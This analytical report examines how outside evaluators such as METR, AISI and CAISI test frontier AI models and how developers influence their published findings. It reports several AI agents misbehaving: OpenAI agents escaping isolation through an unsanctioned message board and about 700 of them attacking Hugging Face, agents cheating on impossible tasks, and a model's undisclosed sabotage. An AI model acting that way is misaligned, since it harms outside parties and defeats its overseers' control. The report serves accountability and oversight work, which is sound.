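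The larger weakness is that METR could not check much of what Anthropic told it. When it announced the 2025 review, METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many claims and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. METR caught a wrong answer about training and a miscounted survey response because Anthropic looked into METR's questions and reported facts that weakened its own case, which a developer trying to deceive METR would not have done.

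Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 so readers know how much trust in the company an audit requires. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at company-wide risks. At AAL-3, auditors take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out deception serious enough to affect their conclusions.

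An auditor at the lowest level might accept Anthropic's written answer about pressure on the chain of thought and ask a follow-up question. One with more access might read the training records and interview several engineers. At the highest level, the auditor would also have to establish that the records were genuine and complete. METR's reviews of Anthropic probably belong near the top of AAL-1, since METR saw confidential documents but still depended on Anthropic's answers and summaries.

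Brundage and colleagues, whose co-authors include METR staff, recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so no audit can currently rule out serious deception by the company. Publishing a review's level would at least stop readers from mistaking a careful review of a company's argument for an independent investigation of the company.

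An external review may also not happen at all. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, had the power to request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

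## Government testers and official rules

A non-profit like METR can examine only what a company agrees to show it. A government could demand access by law, but AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models by agreement. (The US government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Both have public money and, unlike METR, can draw on secret intelligence. But they answer to governments, which may have reasons to keep a result quiet.

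### Access by agreement

AISI has no direct regulatory powers, and nobody in the US government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in May 2026, CAISI also "lacks permanent legal standing", because Congress had not passed any of the proposals to write it into law.

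CAISI made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and later renegotiated them. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST, says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

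An American company that refuses to take part in government testing still risks having its models restricted or delayed. The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in those decisions, but a company may be more willing to give CAISI access when other officials can delay a release.

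The most important terms, which cover whether a developer may comment on a draft, ask for cuts or stop publication, are not public in either country. NIST's announcement mentions information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" but neither comments nor publication. A week later the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which is more than either government has disclosed about its own agreements.

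### How AISI prepares a test

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a fairly detailed account of the institute's procedure as of October 2024. AISI wrote that it designs its experiments and drafts its report before it connects to the model. The draft includes the headline claims AISI expects to make, and research directors and outside advisers review it. AISI calls this preregistration.

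Suppose the draft commits AISI to reporting "a significant increase in capability" if a model completes at least six of ten simulated attacks, and the model completes seven. A developer who wants milder wording then has to argue against a rule that AISI wrote before anyone knew the score. This protects AISI from pressure and from its own temptation to fit an interpretation to the results afterward. Readers benefit less because the plan, like OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss, has not been published.

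AISI leaves the final prompts and settings out of the plan because it has to adapt them to each model. It wants the developer's staff who know the model best to help with this through regular technical discussions before and during the test. It asks them about elicitation and safeguards, and requests the company's own test results, which it uses for calibration.

The developer's results can reveal a broken test set-up. If a model scores 80% in the developer's tests and 30% in AISI's, someone has probably made a mistake. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, recommends a similar check, in which evaluators first try a few questions, compare the results with published scores, and investigate any large discrepancy.

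With the two to five questions that the network suggests for this first trial, the check can find only large faults. A model that can answer 80% of such questions will get two or fewer out of five right about 6% of the time. A fault that cuts its accuracy to 30% raises that chance to 84%, so the evaluator will probably notice. A fault that cuts its accuracy only to 70% raises the chance to 16%, so the evaluator will probably miss it.

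Comparing scores with the developer's can also bias the evaluator's result. An evaluator who looks for errors only when the two scores differ will tend toward the developer's score. If both have made the same mistake, their scores will match and nobody will look for it. Evaluators should read some transcripts even when the scores match, and ideally see the developer's results only after recording their own.

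### When the developer hears the results

AISI says it needs enough time to report back to the developer before release. In 2024, it described three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they turn up something concerning or surprising, AISI adds one to two weeks of manual work, in which staff look for new attacks and better ways to elicit the capability. If there is a large jump in capability or a worrying result at this stage, outside experts test the model for several more weeks, sometimes with studies of how much it helps people do a task.

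AISI needs more time when early results are worse, and by then the release date is closer. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order asks companies for access up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. AISI's three stages together could easily take longer than 30 days, not counting the time the developer needs to reply or fix anything.

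AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the final one. That would give both sides more time to discuss the results, but it would also let the developer answer any bad finding by saying that the released model is different. AISI acknowledged that it did not yet know how to define "similar" precisely. The simplest protection would be to repeat the most worrying tests on the final version.

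### What AISI publishes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that it does not certify models as safe and cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. AISI therefore withholds some results itself. Without seeing the terms of its agreements with developers, readers cannot tell whether a missing result was too dangerous to publish, commercially confidential, or unwelcome to the company.

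AISI has made its findings public in several forms. In November 2024, AISI and its American counterpart announced a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December 2025, AISI published trends from tests of more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Those results were aggregated, so they are more useful for following the field than for judging one release.

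More recently, OpenAI published AISI's pre-deployment findings on GPT-5.6 Sol in its own system card. It included some unflattering ones, such as the undisclosed sabotage. But unless the agreement lets AISI approve the text, OpenAI decides which findings to include, how to word them and what explanation to add.

### How much of the test to reveal

In *Early lessons*, AISI described two problems it had not solved. The first was how much of its method to share with companies. A developer that doesn't know what AISI did has little reason to trust a result and no way to fix the fault behind it. But if AISI shares everything, the developer can train its next model on the test, deliberately or by accident.

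The developer may see the test questions even if AISI doesn't share them, because they often have to pass through the developer's servers. AISI therefore mentions guarantees that the company will not log the questions. METR avoided this problem with DeepSeek-R1 by using another company's servers, but an evaluator can't do that when only the developer has the model.

The problem is hardest with safeguards. To close a loophole, the developer usually needs to see the prompt that exploited it, but that prompt is no longer a fair test once the model has been trained to refuse it. Testers can share some of the attacks and withhold the rest. Suppose AISI finds 40 prompts that get past a model's safeguards and gives the developer 20 of them. After the repair, only 1 of those 20 still works, but 14 of the other 20 do. AISI then knows the developer blocked particular prompts without fixing the underlying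 weakness. If it had shared all 40, the repair would have looked nearly complete.

ISED, the Canadian government department, similarly proposes that evaluators keep some test questions private and compare a model's performance on the private and public ones. A much higher score on the public questions suggests that the model saw them in training. ISED warns that developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators may need to hold back a large share.

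### How to tell a developer about a security risk

AISI's other problem was how to tell a developer about findings that might bear on national security. It said only that it was "developing our understanding" of this. One of AISI's main advantages is that it can use government information about who might attack and how, but this makes disclosure difficult because a judgement that a model is dangerous may depend on that information.

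Suppose a model explains a laboratory step that seems harmless to the developer's biologists, but AISI knows from intelligence that this step has been holding up a hostile group. AISI could tell the developer to block the answer without saying why. The developer would then have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence, as readers usually do. It also couldn't correct AISI if the intelligence rested on a technical misunderstanding.

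ISED suggests adapting the level of detail to the audience. The public should get enough to understand the result, governments and other trusted bodies may get more sensitive material, and developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to improve their models. This works well for a loophole in a safeguard, which the developer is entitled to know about, but a government may be unwilling to give a company secret intelligence at all. A security-cleared employee at the developer could sometimes see the intelligence, but colleagues and readers would then have to rely on that person's word.

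### Fixing the model and changing the conclusion

OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its work with AISI and CAISI "led to concrete improvements in our systems". It mentions capability assessments and safeguards against biological misuse but does not describe the improvements. OpenAI had been more specific in September 2025, when it reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and had built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities in its biological safeguards, and that some of those reports led to engineering fixes.

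A developer that fixes a model in response to a finding does not compromise the evaluator's independence. The finding remains true of the version tested, and the evaluator can test the repaired version to see whether the fix worked. By contrast, when a developer's comment changes the evaluator's conclusion, only the description of the model changes.

Suppose a model's safeguards let through 12 of 100 dangerous requests. The developer adds a filter, the evaluator repeats the test, and 2 get through. The evaluator should publish both figures, because the first shows what the developer's own checks had missed. Now suppose the developer changes nothing but argues that 8 of the 12 answers were too vague to help an attacker, and the evaluator reports 4. The developer might be right, but an expert other than the developer should judge that, preferably without knowing which answers the developer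 disputes.

A developer's promise to fix the fault before release falls between these cases. If the evaluator softens its conclusion because of the promise, it is reporting on a model that nobody has tested. It would do better to report the result, mention the promise, and say whether it had the chance to check the fix.

Published fixes are also a poor measure of how much a government tester found. Transformer points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, since AISI has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI may also have reported vulnerabilities privately, perhaps because they were classified, and the companies may have fixed them without saying so.

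### The US government stops publication

Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that US officials had instructed CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the new executive order (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by Hindustan Times). The same sources said White House officials had also ordered the announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI removed. CAISI continued testing models internally.

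The pressure on CAISI apparently did not come from the largest developers. OpenAI had talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. An evaluator can therefore be unable to publish even when no developer can veto its reports. By November CAISI had still not resumed publishing, so it had no recent pre-deployment report to compare with AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol.

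Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials also asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The Associated Press gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would have difficulty spotting one as long as CAISI publishes nothing.

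The government finished a voluntary framework for these reviews by the beginning of August and kept it secret. CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", but he did not disclose the review's findings.

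The secrecy also rules out public notices of blocked reports. If a company can take part without the public knowing, the absence of an adverse report may mean that the model passed, failed, or was never tested.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four federal agencies for the framework and related records. The White House argued that parts of the process must stay secret and that national-security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. At the end of October, the government refused to release any of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post based on the government's index, counts 30 withheld records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page text of the framework.

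The government has a good case for withholding details that would help someone carry out an attack, but a much weaker one for withholding the whole framework. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that the government could safely publish the criteria and the definition of a covered model. The government could also safely publish any rules on whether a company may comment on or block a finding, since knowing them would not help anyone build a weapon.

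### What the written rules cover

The network's best-practice document is non-binding guidance. It could have settled some of these questions for the network's ten members, but it excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of AI agents, safeguards and a model's propensities, which account for most of the disputed results on GPT-5 and its successors. It gives sound advice on running automated tests, such as keeping full logs and recording every change to the prompts, but it does not cover developers' comments on drafts or their redactions, conflicts of interest, or the disclosure of disagreements.

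ISED's proposal, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote, isn't binding either, but it covers more of what readers need. It recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer and any potential conflict of interest, so that readers can decide whether they want further independent testing. The disclosure would presumably include free access to models as well as payment. ISED also explains what an evaluator should withhold, such as dangerous test questions and methods for defeating safeguards, and recommends describing them in general terms instead. But this guidance covers only the evaluator's own decisions, and ISED does not discuss cuts that a developer demands, comments on a draft, or what to publish when the two sides disagree.

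The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is closer to regulation. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators for models that could pose the most serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

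The code also addresses the logging problem that AISI described. A signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external evaluator's tests without the evaluator's permission. The signatory includes any available reports by the evaluators in the report it files with the EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows, and does not have to endorse them. A regulator can therefore read an evaluator's disagreement in the evaluator's own words, but the public may never see it because the full report goes to the AI Office. The code sets no procedure for a developer's comments on a draft and does not require a list of disputed points. Its criteria for a qualified evaluator cover expertise, security and confidentiality, but not financial ties.

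Illinois law requires developers to have audits from 2028. This removes one of a developer's strongest powers, which is to refuse all outside examination. The requirement does not by itself stop a company from choosing a sympathetic auditor or disputing every unfavourable sentence in the audit report. Nobody knows yet how auditors and companies in Illinois will handle such disputes, because the first audits are more than a year away.

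In September 2026, six American companies signed a one-page White House accord that commits them to internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

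## Two METR reports of 2026 and how company comments changed them

METR published two reports in 2026 that explain how the companies it examined could influence the text. The *Frontier Risk Report*, released in May, covers the AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR did not need any company's approval for the report's text. In August, METR released a joint investigation with Redwood Research of OpenAI agents that had attacked another company during an internal test. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from that report, and it commented on drafts four times.

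### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR's earlier reports mostly dealt with one model at a time. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into a public report on the industry.

The pilot ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. It also supplied non-public information about the model's capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report after these decisions. It sent the companies a draft one week before planned publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments, for accuracy or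 to add information. The final report was more than 300 pages long, according to the law firm Neal & Leroy, which advised METR on the agreements.

The companies approved the facts before they saw the public argument. This made it harder for a company to withhold a fact because it objected to how METR had used that fact. But each company had already read METR's private report on it, so it could guess which facts would look bad.

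METR had also seen evidence it couldn't cite. If a company kept the best evidence for a conclusion private, METR would still have good reason to believe the conclusion, but readers couldn't distinguish it from a poorly supported one.

METR's main finding was that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not to make one highly robust. Unlike OpenAI with the GPT-5.6 Sol report, the four companies had no right to approve the text, so those terms, rather than the companies' tolerance, explain why this unflattering finding appeared.

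METR's announcement, as reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, said the companies had "no editorial control". That is accurate about the wording, but a company that decides which private facts about itself may appear still has considerable control over the contents.

### What METR left out

METR admitted that its need for good working relationships with companies had affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

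An evaluator should drop claims it can't defend, but applying this standard only to criticism can bias a report. If a draft contains five weak criticisms of a company and five equally weak compliments, cutting only the criticisms makes the report too favourable, even though each cut is reasonable. METR described this standard only for unflattering claims, so readers don't know whether it was as strict with flattering ones.

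A better reason to avoid comparisons is that publishing incident counts by company would teach every company to share less next time. If one company tells METR about 20 incidents and three others report two each, the first may have the worst-behaved models, or it may look harder and share more. Publishing only the industry total of 26 protects the most open company, but it may also protect the most careless one. A customer or regulator dealing with one particular company also learns little from the total.

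METR's ordinary confidentiality rules are less strict on this point. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff should base comments about AI companies only on public information and avoid sweeping statements about them. But they may say, for example, that METR found one lab's model better than another's at general autonomy tasks. METR could therefore have made some specific comparisons from public results without breaking its rules, so its caution in the May report was a further concession.

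### Leaving without notice

A company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, at any time before it approved the release of non-public information. Since the private report came before this approval, a company could read METR's findings and then withdraw, and the public would never know it had taken part.

This creates a selection effect, because the companies that remain may differ from those that joined. The effect matters especially in a report on a whole industry, where readers want to know whether any company has a serious problem. Suppose five companies join, each with a 20% chance of having such a problem. If none leaves, the report has a 67% chance of including at least one company with a problem. If half of the affected companies leave after reading their private reports, that chance falls to 41%. Readers would then get too favourable a picture of the industry, even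 if METR described every remaining company accurately.

Nothing METR has published suggests that a company left. The selection effect limits what readers can infer about other developers, but it doesn't make the findings about the four named companies wrong, since all four stayed. The rule against commenting on companies based on non-public information would also prevent METR's staff from mentioning a withdrawal in an interview.

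The option could affect the text even if nobody used it. While a company was deciding which facts to release, METR knew it might lose the company's entire contribution if the two argued over one of them. That risk ended once the company gave its approval, so METR's bargaining position was weakest while the companies were choosing the evidence.

METR let companies withdraw silently to make them more willing to join an untested process, and a report on four companies that can leave is more useful than no report. Withdrawals also become harder to hide when the exercise is repeated. METR's website lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. If one of the original four were missing from that report, readers would notice and could ask why. For newcomers, METR could publish how many companies began and how many finished, without naming those that left. If the group is small enough for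 people to guess the names, METR could announce all the participants at the start.

### Two days at OpenAI become six

The August investigation covered one incident at one company. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a hacking test. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

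The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked them to add the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the bad behaviour.

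METR had recently proposed a much broader kind of investigation. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes it, investigators would examine whether the misbehaviour came from particular training runs, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The agreement with OpenAI excluded all of these questions, as well as whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.

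The investigators could therefore ask whether the test had contributed to the attack, but not how OpenAI's training had contributed. They found that the test had played a part because many of its tasks couldn't be completed in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. A researcher also mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took on work from each other, but investigating that was out of scope. A reader could conclude that a badly made test was to blame, although nobody had compared its contribution with that of the training.

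OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, explaining that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators' evidence supported this. But agents continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after that date, so the period suits a report on what happened to Hugging Face better than one on how well OpenAI controls its models. The Decoder reports that METR accepts a case for narrow early investigations, since a full one could take weeks or months. That justifies starting with seven questions, but not leaving the others unanswered once the urgent work is done.

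The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because the data they first received was incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators concluded about them |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Too much uncertainty about completeness for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A minority of the activity related to the attack |
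| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |

OpenAI had selected the early transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack. This is a sensible way to find the most dramatic cases, but it is likely to miss agents that mainly planned or coordinated. After the first visit, the investigators asked for a broader set and offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying that collecting everything would take substantial additional time.

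To measure the gap, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board during the second visit and found that 15 concerned the attack. They could trace only three of those 15 (20%) to an agent in their transcripts, though with so few messages the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7% to 45%. OpenAI then repeated the analysis with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. It put the true share at roughly 30% because the search missed some matches.

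OpenAI's comments improved the evidence. Its staff could run the larger check quickly, and it confirmed a fault in the data OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then used a simple search to find agents that had used the message board, and provided about 1,200 of their transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set or to a script written by one of those agents.

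The investigators also used the extra transcripts to correct a misinterpretation. They had taken a recurring term in the messages to mean a phase of one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had helped to organise the others. They might never have learned this by rereading the transcripts they already had.

### OpenAI's model as an assistant investigator

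Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators could not read all this material and gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold over the three visits so that they could process the data quickly. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

The investigators depended on an OpenAI model for some of the interpretation, and about 5% of the agents in the attack had been instances of the same model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. The investigators worried that its summaries might be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception. The model also made ordinary errors, such as missing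 a large amount of data when preparing a draft figure. The investigators did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

A second model from another company could have read a sample of the same transcripts, and the investigators could have looked at the cases where it disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might well refuse to send confidential transcripts to a rival's servers, but a model with public weights could run on OpenAI's own machines. This check would help show whether the charitable readings came from GPT-5.6 Sol in particular, though it would miss errors common to both models.

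### What OpenAI's comments changed

OpenAI gave feedback on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August, and the report came out on 26 August. Some of the feedback consisted of redactions. Wijk and colleagues responded to the rest by making corrections and editing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

Changes to emphasis can matter as much as cuts. If an evaluator moves a finding from the summary to page 60, most readers will miss it, even though it is still in the report. The same applies to tone, since "agents ignored the limits of their task" and "agents sometimes exceeded the limits of their task" could describe the same transcripts. OpenAI's suggestions may all have made the report fairer, but outsiders can't judge that without the earlier drafts or a list of the edits.

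OpenAI's formal powers do not reliably indicate how much it influenced the text. It had the right to approve METR's entire report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR said the review had not led it to change the tone. In August, METR described OpenAI's power as the right to redact non-public information, but the investigators did change the tone. Four rounds of discussion with helpful people who had invited them back twice may have influenced them more than a contractual veto that OpenAI hardly used.

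The investigators did not have the same opportunity to comment on OpenAI's account. Fortune reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as their 91-page report. OpenAI's report drew partly on their work, but they had not seen it before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Because the two reports appeared together, readers could easily assume that the investigators had reviewed OpenAI's.

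OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning the investigators could quote. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts, but the public one could contain only 30. They quoted the excerpts they considered most important and paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets. They left out one passage because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it responsibly. The brackets are useful because a paraphrase contains an interpretation. If an agent's words could express either a plan or a passing thought, the person paraphrasing them usually has to choose one meaning.

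### What a redaction statement covers

Both reports begin with a redaction statement. In the August report, METR writes that, except where the text notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The May statement is almost identical but covers all four companies.

Readers learn from such a statement that METR saw the removed material and did not think any unmarked cut had removed important support for its conclusions. Without the statement, they would have to guess. Like an auditor's opinion, it can be clean or qualified, so a company that wants a clean one has a reason to let the evaluator disclose important redactions.

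The two reports differ in how fully they mark changes in the text. For the August report, the investigators worked with OpenAI to agree on a description of each redaction where it occurred. For example, readers can see from a note in the text that OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and that this missing context might help explain the attack. The statement at the top covered any important redactions that the investigators and OpenAI could not agree on how to describe.

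The investigators first estimated that gaps in the transcripts accounted for 7.5% of the agents' activity after the agents found the message board. They considered this too high and lowered it to 3–4%, but OpenAI removed their reasons in another marked redaction. Readers therefore can't check the reasons for the adjustment, but they can compare it with the investigators' tracing of the 100 random messages, two of which came from these gaps. That fits the lower figure, though the sample is too small to exclude the higher one.

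In May, METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective, and that companies had removed a number of interesting details supporting its key claims without the redactions being marked. Suppose METR knows of ten incidents that support a conclusion, and a company removes four. If the other six are enough to support the conclusion, METR can truthfully state that no highly relevant material was removed. But a reader who wants to know how common such incidents are would be missing 40% of the evidence without knowing it.

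The words "our conclusions" also limit the statement to METR's own judgment, and another expert might have read the missing material differently. The statement doesn't cover criticisms METR dropped on its own initiative, findings it moved to a less prominent place, or questions the company kept out of scope. It also can't cover facts the company never shared.

The judgement about whether a missing passage is important enough to mention may be biased. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were aware of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and acknowledged that this had influenced decisions they made during drafting, editing and redaction. Judging a passage's importance is a decision of this kind, so readers have to rely on the same judgement that the statement is supposed to reassure them about.

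An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing the number and type of redactions, for instance "14 passages, nine of them about model training". Counting redactions requires less judgement than assessing their importance, and a large number would prompt readers to ask questions. A second organisation that doesn't need the company's cooperation could also read the full text and sign the statement. The company would have to trust another group with its secrets, but only a few people would need to see them.

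### Independence and the cost of access

METR's rules on conflicts of interest deal mainly with money. METR relies on donations, supplemented by a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It commits to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports.

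Apollo Research, by contrast, holds in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation for their work. Payment would let more organisations afford to do evaluations, while METR's rule removes the most obvious reason to please a company. But METR's rule allows free use of models. The August investigation used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits in six days. The investigators spent the credits on analysing OpenAI's data, so the credits were not income, but the investigation could hardly have taken place without them.

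Access is harder to replace than credits. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which involved a partnership with the developer. If the leading companies stopped cooperating, METR could still test public models, as it did with DeepSeek's, but it would lose most of the work that distinguishes it from other research groups.

Donors create a milder pressure, because METR has to show them that its access produces valuable results. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the May report "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date" and said the breadth and depth of the work had let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. The May report's own summary was more careful, warning that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Both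 descriptions may be true, since the evidence was unusually broad and the companies could still leave or redact. Anyone who read only the version for donors would miss the warning about accountability.

Critics objected to calling the August report independent because OpenAI had set the scope and supplied the data, and could remove non-public facts. They argued that hardly any other industry would accept such an arrangement as independent. They also pointed out that OpenAI could punish an unwelcome report by not inviting the investigators next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made a similar point to Reuters about evaluators with privileged access: "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost".

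The investigators stood by their claims and conclusions on the seven questions. They praised OpenAI for answering their questions and sharing more data when asked, and considered the exercise an excellent precedent. They defended the compromises by arguing that companies need some reason to share information about serious incidents voluntarily. Other companies may not invite outsiders if the first to do so gets the harshest possible report.

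The critics are right about the terms, and by Adan and colleagues' definition the investigation was only partly independent. Its conclusions may still be correct. OpenAI allowed the investigators to report the unflattering finding that agents had joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. The account of the message board is weaker evidence of OpenAI's openness because, as Fortune notes, OpenAI had already revealed it at a security conference three weeks earlier.

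Whether the compromises were worthwhile depends on how much they removed and how many future investigations they made possible, and outsiders can't measure either. Readers of this report lose what was removed, while readers of later reports get most of the benefit. The argument for compromising also holds only while access is voluntary. If a law required developers to admit investigators after a serious incident, an evaluator would have much less to gain from a gentler tone.

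## Evaluators working inside companies: the dispute over who controls the findings

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman also promised employee-level access at OpenAI, and within days OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters reported that both companies had been asking evaluators for significant control over what they could publish.

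A company can give up control over an evaluator's findings and still control the evidence for them. Much of the dispute since September has been about the difference between these two kinds of control.

### The contract talks

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own staff watch the embedded teams, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

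Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

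OpenAI had not always followed that practice. The contract excerpts it published in 2025 required written approval before publication. In a pilot that ended on 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Reuters reports that the two evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more transparency in future. Their report on the Hugging Face attack, from the same summer, included a redaction statement and marked individual cuts. Readers therefore can't infer the terms of one report from another, even when the company and the evaluators are the same.

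Anthropic has a reasonable case for its probation period. A newcomer may misread unfamiliar data or mishandle a secret, and either would harm Anthropic. But a right to approve the whole report lets Anthropic block much more than mistakes and secrets.

### The terms the companies signed

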